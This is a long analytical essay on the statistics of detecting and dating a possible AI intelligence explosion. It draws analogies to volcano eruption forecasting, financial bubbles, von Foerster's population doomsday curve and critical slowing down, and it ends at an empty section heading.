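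Albert Shiryaev's approach starts from a prior probability that the change begins in any given period, for example 1% per month. Each new reading updates the probability that the change has already begun, and the alarm goes off when that probability is high enough. A decision-maker would most like to have this probability, but calculating it requires a prior for the start of an intelligence explosion, and the choice of prior could affect the date of the alarm as much as the data do.

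For a change to a new constant level, Xie and colleagues give the delay of the best procedures as approximately

delay ≈ |log α| / D

where α is the false-alarm rate per observation and D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. For a shift in the average of readings like these, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. At a shift of 0.1, making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 460 extra readings. At a shift of 1, it costs about five. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) likewise finds long delays for faint changes and short ones otherwise.

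A runaway would begin as a faint change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models feedback as passing smoothly through the level at which it sustains itself, so a loop that has just crossed that level may look like ordinary acceleration. The change then grows, which the classical formula does not include.

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to changes that keep growing. The detection delay is approximately the time the total expected evidence since the change takes to reach |log α|. In one example, the average reading grows exponentially after the change, as infections do early in a pandemic wave. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of |log α|, so a monitor can make false alarms far rarer with little added delay. But if the evidence per observation fades in inverse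 proportion to the time since the change, the total grows too slowly for good detection. A burst of AI progress that gradually settled back to the old trend could be hard to identify for this reason.

Their result suggests a way to extend the cube-root law to an unknown starting date. For small ideas, the expected evidence after n ideas is about ℓ²n³/6, and setting this equal to |log α| gives another cube-root law. Suppose each idea is a 1% idea and one false alarm is allowed every ten years, which is about one in 1,860 ideas at the baseline rate. After a small correction for the size of the later steps, the delay is about 150 ideas, which leaves around 9.3 months until the blow-up. The observer who knew the starting date had 10.1 months. Not knowing it shortens the warning by only about 0.8 months, because evidence builds up so fast once the acceleration is under way. This is a heuristic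 calculation, not a theorem about the model of Li and colleagues. It still assumes that the baseline and the strength are known, and it relies on an approximation meant for very rare false alarms. It would not be reliable with only eight or nine doublings.

Page's simple running total is not enough in practice. Each possible starting date implies a different path for the readings that follow, so the monitor has to keep testing many dates at once. A new reading can also move the most plausible date earlier. In an example by Liang and colleagues, the first two readings point to a change at the second, but an extreme third reading moves the best estimate back to the first. To limit the computation, they test only a window of recent dates, which has to be longer than the expected delay. If the speed of growth after the change is also unknown, their procedure tries a range of speeds for every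 date and uses the best fit.

There may be no reliable formula for how AI progress would accelerate. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) discusses approaching aircraft, satellite debris and new epidemics, where nobody knows in advance how the signal will grow. A cautious design can still guarantee that it will detect every scenario on a specified list, but for AI it is difficult to decide which scenarios belong on that list.

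### A worked example with noisy readings

Observers usually see AI progress as a series of scores, not as a list of dated ideas. Suppose that capability follows the smooth growth law with ε at 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which puts the blow-up at 16.65 months. The observer measures the natural logarithm of capability at the start and then once a month. Each reading has an independent random error, and the observer knows the typical size of these errors, called the scatter. With a scatter of 0.3 log units, a reading is typically off by about a third, or two months of progress at the initial pace. With a scatter of 0.1, it is typically off by about 10%, or roughly three weeks.

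Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and acceleration bends it upwards. The observer fits a curve with a squared term and announces acceleration if that term's coefficient is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. This gives a false-alarm rate of 5% for one planned test. With n readings and a scatter of σ, the standard error is approximately σ√(180/n⁵), so it falls quickly as the record gets longer. The smaller error hardly helps at first, because the curve is still nearly straight.

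The table gives the chance that a single test run in each month detects acceleration. These numbers come from applying the test to the growth law with the exact standard error, not from any published study.

| Month of the test | Months left to blow-up | Chance of detection, scatter 0.1 | Chance of detection, scatter 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.6 | 16% | 8% |
| 8 | 8.6 | 44% | 13% |
| 9 | 7.6 | 69% | 18% |
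| 10 | 6.6 | 92% | 27% |
| 11 | 5.6 | over 99% | 42% |
| 12 | 4.6 | over 99% | 65% |
| 13 | 3.6 | over 99% | 89% |

With a scatter of 0.1, a test first becomes more likely than not to detect the acceleration in month 9, when 7.6 months remain, though it would still miss it 31% of the time. With a scatter of 0.3, this happens in month 12, when 4.6 months remain, and the test would miss the acceleration 35% of the time. An observer who wants to miss no more than 5% of real cases, as in the table by Li and colleagues, has to wait until month 11 with the smaller scatter, which leaves 5.6 months, or month 14 with the larger one, which leaves 2.6 months.

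By month 12, the growth rate is already 3.6 times its initial value and the doubling time is down to about five and a half weeks. People working in AI would surely have noticed that something was happening. It is still hard for the test to distinguish acceleration from a steady trend, because most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the last few readings, and two or three high readings in a row could also be luck.

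Checking every month delays detection by only about a month. If the observer plans ten monthly tests, from month 4 to month 13, and divides the 5% chance of a false alarm equally among them, the signal has to exceed 2.576 standard errors in each test instead of 1.645. The first test with a better than even chance of detecting acceleration then comes in month 10 for the smaller scatter and month 13 for the larger one, instead of months 9 and 12. The delay is short because the expected signal grows by about 40% a month at this stage.

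An observer can detect acceleration sooner if a long record of steady growth has already established the old trend line precisely and they know when a departure from it would have begun. The test can then look for a gap between the readings and the old line, instead of estimating the line and the bend from the same few points. A single test first has a better than even chance of detecting the acceleration in month 5 with a scatter of 0.1 and in month 8 with a scatter of 0.3, leaving 11.6 and 8.6 months of warning. Both are four months earlier than without this knowledge, and for the noisier readings that is a larger gain than cutting the scatter to a third would give. The observer needs to have collected comparable measurements before the acceleration starts. If the growth rate or the benchmark had already changed during that earlier record, there would be no reliable line to compare against.

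## Once acceleration is visible, can the date of the extreme be forecast?

Forecasting the date of the blow-up is harder than detecting acceleration. An observer could be certain that growth is speeding up and still not know whether the blow-up is four months or four years away. Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew the growth law and all its parameters.

### What chance alone does to the date

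In the random-arrival model of Li and colleagues, the blow-up date depends on how long the remaining ideas happen to take. The table shows the size of this effect at the start of an explosion, for an observer who knows that ε is 0.39 and the initial doubling time is 4.5 months.

| Idea size | Average time to blow-up | 5% to 95% range | Chance of blow-up within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically zero |
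| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

With 1% gains, the observer can forecast the date to within about five weeks. With doublings, the range covers almost two years.

Li and colleagues prove that, unlike most forecasts, this one doesn't become more accurate relative to the time left as the event gets closer. After each idea, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, so the time left divided by the current average wait for the next idea has the same probability distribution at every stage. If each idea produces one doubling, the average wait is the current doubling time. The time left then averages 4.2 current doubling times, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1.

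The range is therefore 2.1 to 7.1 months if the doubling time is one month, and about 15 to 50 days if it is one week. A shorter doubling time narrows the range, but the late end is always 3.3 times as far away as the early end.

A long wait doesn't bring the next doubling any closer, so every month without one pushes the best forecast date back by a month. When the doubling arrives, the forecast date suddenly moves earlier by one average wait, which is 4.5 months for the first doubling. A company or regulator that published this forecast could easily look incompetent for repeatedly postponing the date and then bringing it much closer, even if its calculations were perfect.

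The time left is most predictable when all ideas are the same size. If each idea is a doubling, the standard deviation of the time left is 37% of the average. Li and colleagues also work out a case in which most ideas are modest and a few are enormous. The standard deviation is then 49% of the average, when the average time left is the same multiple of the current wait as in the doubling case.

### An unknown growth exponent

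Nobody knows ε. Under the smooth growth law, the time left is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so halving ε doubles the time left. Chan and colleagues cite one estimate of the returns ratio with a 90% credible interval from 0.73 to 2.09. A ratio of 0.73 produces no explosion, while a ratio of 2.09 produces a blow-up in about six months.

Li and colleagues convert this interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The 5% to 95% range, calculated from the same distribution, is 5.4 months to nearly 15 years. Chance alone gave a range of 9.7 to 31.9 months, even with doubling-sized ideas.

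The average wait in this calculation is infinite, even though it includes only cases in which a blow-up is certain. The distribution allows ε to be arbitrarily close to zero, and the wait grows without limit as ε approaches zero. For long waits, the chance that the blow-up takes more than t months is about 8.7/t, so each doubling of the horizon, such as from 10 years to 20 or from 20 to 40, adds about six months to the average.

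An infinite average doesn't make an early explosion any less likely, since the median is still 17 months. The expected time to blow-up is therefore useless to report, and a decision-maker would learn much more from the probability of reaching the extreme within one year or within five.

An observer would learn more about ε as growth sped up, which is consistent with the result about relative uncertainty, but would know very little about it at the moment of detection. Suppose the estimate of ε has just passed a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so it is 1.645 standard errors above zero. The 90% interval for ε then runs from zero to twice the estimate. If the best estimate of the time left is eight months, the corresponding interval runs from four months to infinity.

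The interval narrows quickly if the acceleration continues. Once the estimate is three times as large relative to its error as it was at detection, the interval runs from three quarters of the best estimate to one and a half times it. In the earlier example with noisy monthly readings, the signal grew by about 40% a month, so this would take a little over three months. The best estimate of the time remaining would then be nearly five months, with an interval of roughly three and a half to seven. That forecast would be useful, but waiting for it would use up about 40% of the time left at detection.

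All these figures assume that growth keeps following the same law. The three curves compared earlier had the same doubling time at month 5.5 but reached tenfold growth between nine months and almost eight years later. More data can narrow the range of ε within one law without showing that growth is about to stop following it. Volcanoes, landslides and laboratory samples are useful here because researchers have recorded many cases in which acceleration ended in an extreme.

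### Extrapolating to an eruption

Earthquakes often become more frequent before a volcano erupts, as rock cracks under rising stress. The volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a way to turn this acceleration into a date in 1988, now called the failure forecast method. It assumes that the rate of earthquakes follows

rate = k/(t_f − t)^p

where t_f is the time of failure, k sets the scale and p sets how sharply the rate accelerates. If p is 1, the inverse of the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_f. According to *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018), Voight fitted this line by least squares to estimate the eruption time.

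Suppose a volcano has 10 earthquakes a day on day 0, 12.5 on day 10 and 16.7 on day 20. The inverse rates, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, fall by 0.02 every ten days, so they will reach zero on day 50. In the growth law for AI, the inverse of the growth rate also falls in a straight line to zero, so a monitor of AI progress who extrapolated shrinking doubling times would in effect be using Voight's method.

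The line is straight only if p is 1. Otherwise, extending the current slope gives a predicted time left equal to the true time left divided by p. The prediction is half the true value when p is 2 and double it when p is 0.5. In the AI growth law, the inverse growth rate has a p of 1 for every positive ε, so this error would arise only if the law were wrong.

Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, also point out that least squares assumes the errors in the inverse rate follow a bell curve, and that the forecast can be biased and imprecise if they don't. Earthquake counts are whole numbers, so a bell curve is doubtful when there are few earthquakes. Fitting the times of the individual earthquakes instead gives more reliable forecasts.

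*Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) compares three versions of the method on eruptions whose dates are known. The next table shows three of the cases, and its last two columns give the smallest and largest errors among the three versions' central forecasts. All of these forecasts gave dates later than the actual eruptions.

| Days left before the eruption | Days left according to the forecasts | Smallest error | Largest error |
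|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60–110 | 40 days late | 90 days late |
| 15 | 33–52 | 18 days late | 37 days late |
| 17 | 21–38 | 4 days late | 21 days late |

In the first case, the forecasts put the eruption three to five and a half times as far away as it really was. The ranges around the forecasts varied just as much. One version's range ran from 89 days before its central date to 384 days after it, which reflects the real uncertainty but is little help in deciding when to evacuate. Another version's central date was 40 days too late, with a range of about 18 days on either side, so the eruption came about three weeks before the range began. That version usually had the narrowest ranges, and it tended to be right only when the eruption was close.

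*Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes* reports that extrapolation of the inverse rate is widely used, but that it and other methods have successfully predicted only a limited number of catastrophic events, despite decades of investment in high-precision monitoring. It attributes much of this to the irregular progress of cracking, which tends to come in sudden bursts separated by quiet periods that get shorter as failure approaches. A smooth curve will give too early a date if it is fitted during a burst, and too late a date if it is fitted during a quiet period.

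Even this record probably makes the method look better than it is, since most tests look back at cases that ended in failure. The researcher already knows that the acceleration led to an eruption and where the data should end, which a volcanologist on duty can't know. Some volcanic unrest also dies down without an eruption, so a collection of eruptions can't show how often the method would have forecast one that never came. For a possible intelligence explosion, that false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the accuracy of the date.

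A good fit also reveals little about the mechanism. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* notes that some sequences of regularly spaced volcanic earthquakes accelerate as the failure forecast method predicts, although it is unclear how the gradual failure of rock could explain them. AI growth could likewise fit a blow-up curve closely for a reason unrelated to self-improvement, such as a temporary surge in spending.

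### Why some failures are easier to date

Vasseur and colleagues tested one explanation for the method's uneven record. They made glass cylinders by heating packed beads until they fused, stopping at different times so that gas-filled pores made up anywhere from almost none to 45% of the volume. They crushed the cylinders at about 550 °C while sensors recorded the sound of each small crack. For every sample, they fitted the accelerating curve to data from the first 90% of the time to failure and compared the predicted failure time with the actual one.

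Forecasts were much better for the more porous samples. Pores give cracks many places to start and stop them from spreading far, so damage builds up through many small fractures. Dense glass has few weak points, so it stores strain until a crack runs through it, with little cracking beforehand.

When pores made up less than a fifth of a sample's volume, the error could exceed 100% of the whole deformation time. These dense samples broke before the predicted date, and only about a tenth of the time was left when the record stopped. With an error that large, the predicted total lifetime was more than twice the real one, and the predicted remaining time was more than ten times too long. The dense samples also gave off fewer sounds, and their acceleration looked more like an exponential, which has no end date to extrapolate to.

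The result resembles the effect of idea size in the random-arrival model, where an explosion made of 1% gains is far easier to date than one made of doublings. Dense glass is a worse case, though, because the law used for the forecast breaks down and the glass fails earlier than predicted. In the model, growth still follows its law and large ideas only make the timing more random, so forecasts can be too early or too late. If AI progress depended on a few large advances, either problem could arise, and a forecaster who allowed only for random timing would be overconfident.

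Vasseur and colleagues suggest using what is known about a material to correct the forecast. They could crush many similar samples and measure how the bias changed with porosity. A similar correction would be difficult for AI self-improvement because there are no past intelligence explosions from which to estimate it.

### Dragon kings and financial bubbles

The physicist Didier Sornette is much more optimistic about dating extremes. Many quantities, such as earthquake energies, follow a power law, in which large events are rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. Sornette's "dragon kings" are extremes that belong to a different population from the rest because some special mechanism has amplified them. The mechanism takes time to develop, so an observer might be able to recognise it before the extreme arrives. *Prediction* (2010) contrasts dragon kings with "black swans", a term it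 associates with the common view that a huge event is a small one that happened not to stop, so nothing distinguishes it in advance.

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, presents evidence for "dragon-king" outliers in six areas: city sizes, cracking sounds in failing materials, turbulence, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes. He links these outliers to tipping points and discusses predictions of material failure and the end of financial bubbles.

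His method for bubbles looks for two patterns in prices. The first is faster-than-exponential growth towards a critical date, as in the failure forecast method. The second is a wobble around that growth, with peaks that come closer and closer together. If successive gaps between peaks are 16, 8 and 4 weeks, the remaining gaps should be 2 weeks, 1 week and so on, which add up to 4 weeks. The critical date is therefore four weeks after the last peak. The usual equation is

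ln(price) = A + Bτ^m + Cτ^m cos(ω ln τ + φ)

where τ is the time left until the critical date. In principle, the wobble is valuable because the spacing of the peaks gives information about the date that the overall rise doesn't.

The equation has seven numbers to fit, including the critical date, and the analyst must also choose when the bubble began. A formula this flexible can closely match many price histories, and random ups and downs can look like a few shrinking cycles. A close fit to a past bubble is therefore weak evidence that the method could have dated its end. Stronger evidence would be forecasts published beforehand with deadlines, along with a count of every bubble that failed to burst on time.

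Sornette's claim about prediction needs a signal that appears before most extremes and rarely appears otherwise. Evidence that dragon kings exist doesn't establish such a signal, because an unusually large loss can stand out from a power law after the event even if nothing unusual preceded it.

The glass experiments count against a simple version of the claim that the most extreme events are the most predictable. The dense samples released energy at the highest rate when they broke, and their failures were the hardest to forecast. Sornette could reply that he means systems that approach a tipping point gradually. Vasseur and colleagues find that porous samples behave roughly like that, while dense ones are closer to a sudden change of state. An observer would then have to know which kind of system they are dealing with before they could trust the forecast.

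The wobble probably wouldn't help forecast the blow-up date for AI. In the random-arrival model, Li and colleagues find that it is about 3 parts in 10^15 of the average arrival rate if each idea doubles the speed of progress, and reaches 11% only if each idea makes progress ten times faster. They also measure it by counting back from the actual blow-up date, which a forecaster doesn't have.

Sornette and Anders Johansen also applied a finite-time blow-up model to world population, using data up to 2000. Yakovenko (2025) reports in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and could fit the data with any of the three by adjusting how sharply the curve rose. None of these fits held up against later data, because population growth was already departing from the curve.

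### The population curve that blew up in 2026

Von Foerster's 1960 forecast of world population is the most famous of this kind. Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that population was almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before a date in late 2026. The formula implied a growth rate of about 1 divided by the number of years left, or roughly 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 10% in late 2016. In the AI growth law's notation, ε was about 1.

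Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. They chose the day, Friday 13 November, as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could predict it to within about 10. From Charlemagne's time to 1960, the error fell thirtyfold in years but only from about a quarter to about a seventh of the time left, so most of the improvement came from being closer to the date.

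These estimates assumed that the same curve had applied all along, but newer data suggest that it hadn't. Yakovenko fits population records from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth before about 1700 followed a much slower super-exponential curve, with a blow-up in the year 3130. Growth then switched to a steeper curve with a blow-up in 2030, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1600 with perfect records and the right equation for the time would have predicted a blow-up about eleven centuries later than the newer curve does, and the calculated error in the fit would not have accounted for a change of curve.

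The error of five and a half years was too small even for the later curve, because it covered only the scatter of the data around one type of curve. A change in the curve's sharpness can offset a change in the date, as Johansen and Sornette's three fits showed. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, suggests that a blow-up around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

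For decades, the forecast did surprisingly well. Population was ahead of the curve in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), says it fell behind around 1993. The two dates are nearly compatible, because the curve gives about 5.6 billion people for 1994, close to the real number. Population then quickly fell far behind the curve, which passed 25 billion by 2020, while the United Nations estimated about 8.2 billion people in 2024.

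IBTimes UK reports that the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% in 1963, only three years after the paper appeared. That was well above the 1.6% the curve implied for that year, which is why population stayed ahead of the curve's forecast for so long. But the rate implied by the curve kept rising. It reached 2.3% in 1983, when the real rate had been below its peak for twenty years. Someone tracking the growth rate could have known the forecast was failing at least a decade before someone who only compared population with the curve.

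Extrapolating the inverse can hide the problem even longer. Yakovenko plots 1 divided by population, which turns the approach to a blow-up into a straight line, and describes the data as leaving that line after 2000. But his fitted numbers for 2000 are already 8.5 billion people for the blow-up curve and 5.9 billion for the version that levels off. That gap of 2.6 billion people looks small on the inverse plot because the line has already fallen most of the way to zero. The same would happen with a plot of AI doubling times. The points could appear to follow a straight line over most of the record while the last few, which matter most for the date, had already begun to bend away from it.

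Yet von Foerster and his co-authors were right that population growth had been accelerating for centuries, at a time when standard models predicted it would slow as resources ran short. Yakovenko's refit, with more than sixty years of additional data, moves the blow-up by only about three years. The original equation described past growth well, but extrapolating it to a future date failed.

The date of the alternative outcome, a population peak, has proved just as hard to forecast. Yakovenko now predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drop to 5.8 billion by 2062. bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) reports that current UN estimates put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The two forecasts place the peak half a century apart, although both were made when growth was already known to have slowed.

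Human lifespans and the time people take to have children were a better guide than the curve. Yakovenko argues that growth had to leave the curve once the time left was comparable to a human lifetime. That lifetime plays the same role here as Ord's generation time does for AI. In 1960 the curve implied that population would double by about 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018. The world came close to the first doubling, which would have taken 33 years. The second would have taken 17 years and the third about eight, less time than a newborn needs to grow up and have children.

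## Would critical slowing down give a warning of runaway self-improvement?

Detecting shrinking doubling times and extrapolating them to a date both work only after growth has sped up. Critical slowing down could in principle give an earlier warning. As a stable state weakens, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. The theory is sound and some experiments support it, but AI research may not have the right kind of stable state.

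### How a weakening stable state slows down

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its normal level. A simple model of a stable state under constant disturbance is

dx = −γx dt + s dW

The first term pulls x back towards zero at the recovery rate γ. The second adds random pushes, with s setting their size. After a single push, x halves every 0.693/γ units of time. Under continual pushes, the fluctuations settle into a pattern with

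variance = s²/(2γ)

autocorrelation = e^(−γτ)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it. A value of 0 means no resemblance, and 1 means deviations don't fade between readings. The time between readings is τ. As γ falls towards zero, the effects of old pushes last longer and add to those of new ones, so the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The table shows the results of these formulas for monthly readings.

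| Recovery rate γ per month | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 1 month | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.223 | 3.1 months | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| 0.105 | 6.6 months | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| 0.010 | 69 months | 0.99 | 69 |

The average of x is zero in every row, so someone tracking only the average would notice nothing.

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dakos (2011) explains why recovery slows before a tipping point. His review chapter draws on a 2009 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that collected evidence from climate science, ecology, medicine and finance. His example is the equation dx/dt = m(x − a)(x − b), with b larger than a. The system is stable at a, but if a disturbance pushes it past b, it runs away. A small disturbance from a fades at the rate m(b − a). As a and b move closer together, a smaller push is enough to tip the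 system, and the recovery rate falls in proportion to the gap, reaching zero when they meet.

How early the slowdown becomes noticeable depends on how the gap closes. In a fold, the standard model of a sudden collapse, the gap shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point, so the recovery rate halves only once conditions have moved three quarters of the way there. Dakos reports that slowing usually starts far from the tipping point, but in a fold most of the slowing happens close to that point.

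### Evidence from lakes, climate and markets

Dakos cites laboratory experiments with lasers and neurons as proof that critical slowing down occurs. Natural systems are harder to test because conditions keep changing and nobody can rerun them.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports one of the few experiments on a whole ecosystem. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That lead time is encouraging, but the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so the year is counted back from the end of the transition, not from its start. The researchers also knew what they were changing and could compare the lake with an undisturbed one, whereas the AI industry has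 no undisturbed copy. The title of a later paper, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023), is discouraging even for lakes.

Ancient climate records appear to offer stronger evidence. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) found that autocorrelation rose before all eight of the abrupt shifts they analysed, including the change about 34 million years ago from a tropical climate to one in which ice covered Antarctica. If autocorrelation were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of eight rises would be 1 in 256.

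But all eight records ended in a shift, so, like the volcano records, they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Studying only systems that tipped can also create a misleading signal. A run of random pushes in the same direction can tip a system that has lost no resilience, and just before the system tips, that run looks like slow recovery. Such runs are more common among systems that tipped than among systems in general.

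*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* finds that market prices became more variable before every known crash it examined, but without critical slowing down. Variability also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed, and the rises did not show when a crash would come. A regulator could perhaps treat rising variability as a reason to look more closely, but would need other evidence before taking costly action.

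Dakos adds the example of epilepsy. Variance in the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before a seizure, but predicting seizures far in advance remains very difficult. Even a real signal can come too late, which he considers a key issue for practical use.

### Missing and misleading signals

Some collapses give no such signal, and in others it appears only if the observer measures the right quantity. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that recovery may slow in only one combination of a system's variables, so someone watching a different combination would see nothing unusual. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that choosing the right combination requires detailed knowledge of the approaching tipping point, which researchers often get only after the collapse.

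*Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tests the usual indicators of critical slowing down, autocorrelation and variance, on a cloud-cover system with five variables. Before the tipping point, autocorrelation showed no rising trend in any variable, and variance rose in only one, the fraction of sky covered by cloud. For AI, the indicators could likewise differ between benchmark scores, training efficiency and research output.

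The signal can also be reversed. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems whose stable state gets narrower and steeper before a shift, so disturbances fade faster and both variance and autocorrelation fall.

False alarms can be systematic too. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. AI data could easily produce such false alarms. A record score stands until another model beats it, so successive readings resemble each other even without feedback. Quarterly averages have a similar effect, because averaging smooths out quick recoveries.

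Another difficulty is that an observer has to decide which trend counts as normal and subtract it before measuring recovery. If AI progress accelerates and the observer subtracts a straight line, a smooth curve remains. Neighbouring points on that curve have similar values, which raises the autocorrelation. The observer would then mistake an acceleration already visible on the original chart for critical slowing down. Dakos acknowledges that results depend on how analysts filter the data.

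*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating these signals as hypotheses to investigate further and, where possible, comparing them across several similar systems. This comparison would work less well for AI companies than for separate lakes. The companies copy one another's methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, so one event could lengthen recoveries at all of them at once.

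### How long the record has to be

Theory predicts a smooth rise in autocorrelation, but an observer sees only one history. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) simulates three kinds of tipping point. The rise is clear before each kind when 10,000 histories are averaged, but in a single history the autocorrelation fluctuates so rapidly that the rise is hard to interpret.

A rough calculation shows how much data a monitor would need. Suppose the true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in an early set of readings to 0.8 in a later set, as in the first two rows of the table above. An estimate of autocorrelation φ from n readings has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). With 33 readings in each set, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the rise only half the time. To miss no more than 5% of such rises, the test would need about 134 readings in each set.

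If every new capability record counts as a reading and one arrives every seven weeks, 33 readings take 4.4 years and 134 take 18 years. Even a monitor who knew the early autocorrelation exactly would need about 65 later readings, or almost nine years. In the central example used earlier, full automation leads to blow-up in 16.65 months, enough time for about ten records.

Taking readings more often has limited benefit. The observer has to watch many disturbances arise and fade to measure recovery, and this takes just as long however frequent the readings are. By the same approximation, even continuous observation would shorten the required record by less than half. If disturbances initially halved every seven weeks, each set of readings would still have to cover about a decade.

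Errors in the readings also hide how far recovery has slowed. If the error variance equals the variance of the real fluctuations in the first row of the table, the measured autocorrelation is 0.25 instead of 0.50 in that row, and 0.61 instead of 0.80 in the next. It still rises, but a monitor waiting for it to approach 1 would greatly overestimate how far away the tipping point is.

Dakos suggests comparing neighbouring places instead of waiting for a longer history. In his models of ecosystems, neighbouring patches become more alike before a collapse, and this can be a better warning than a single time series if the patches differ enough and affect one another. For AI, research teams within a company might serve as the patches. Their progress would become more correlated if discoveries by one team increasingly sped up the others, but also if management gave them all a new model on the same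 day.

### No recovery in a runaway

Apart from the statistical problem, critical slowing down may not occur before a runaway, because under the growth law dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), capability has no normal level to return to.

Suppose luck puts AI software 1% ahead of where it would otherwise be. A small lead grows at the rate (1 + ε)g while the software level A grows at the rate g, so the lead grows at the rate εg in percentage terms. The growth rate g also rises at the rate εg, so the 1% lead becomes about 2% by the time g has doubled and about 10% by the time g has increased tenfold. With ε at 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the lead initially grows by 6% a month. Because the lead grows from the start, there is no recovery whose slowing could give a warning.

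Steady exponential growth isn't a suitable starting point either. If ε is zero, a 1% lead stays at 1%, because an early discovery doesn't disappear. Deviations from the trend don't shrink even then, so recovery can't become any slower.

The random-arrival model of Li and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Its disturbances are unusually short or long waits for the next idea. Each wait is independent of the others, both in steady growth and in an explosion, so the waits have no autocorrelation once an observer allows for the falling average wait.

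Slowing down could therefore occur only before the runaway, and only if something pulled progress back to its trend.

### Feedback gain and the approach to a self-sustaining loop

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can provide such a pull. Measure the improvement in each AI generation as the rise in the logarithm of capability. Some of it, b, comes from outside the loop, for example from human ideas and extra chips. The rest comes from the previous improvement. The feedback gain, k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next generation:

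next improvement = b + k × current improvement

If k is below 1, improvements settle at b/(1 − k) per generation, so capability grows exponentially at a steady rate. An extra burst of one unit adds k units in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Its total effect, including the original unit, is 1/(1 − k), and the remaining effect halves every ln 2/ln(1/k) generations. The table shows how the total effect and the half-life rise as k approaches 1. The last column is based on three months per generation.

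| Feedback gain k | Total effect of a one-unit burst | Generations for the burst to halve | Months for the burst to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 units | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 units | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 units | 3.1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 units | 6.6 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 units | 13.5 | 41 |

At a gain of exactly 1, the burst never fades, and each generation improves by b more than the last. Above 1, the improvements grow exponentially from one generation to the next. Critical slowing down therefore occurs in this model as the loop approaches the point where it sustains itself.

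Detecting critical slowing down would still take far too long. The autocorrelation between one generation's improvement and the next equals the gain, k, so distinguishing a gain of 0.5 from one of 0.8 takes 134 generations before the change and 134 after it. If each generation takes three months, that is more than 33 years on either side. With a gain of 0.9, a single burst of improvement takes 20 months to halve. If k rose from 0.6 to 1 within two years, the observer would have only eight generations of data.

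Shorter generations could also reverse the signal. With a gain of 0.5 and six-month generations, a burst halves in six months. With a gain of 0.8 and one-month generations, it halves in about three. Anyone measuring recovery in calendar time would conclude that progress was becoming more stable, although the loop was much closer to sustaining itself. They would have to measure recovery in generations instead, which requires the generation times that Ord wants companies to report.

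### Reactors and epidemics

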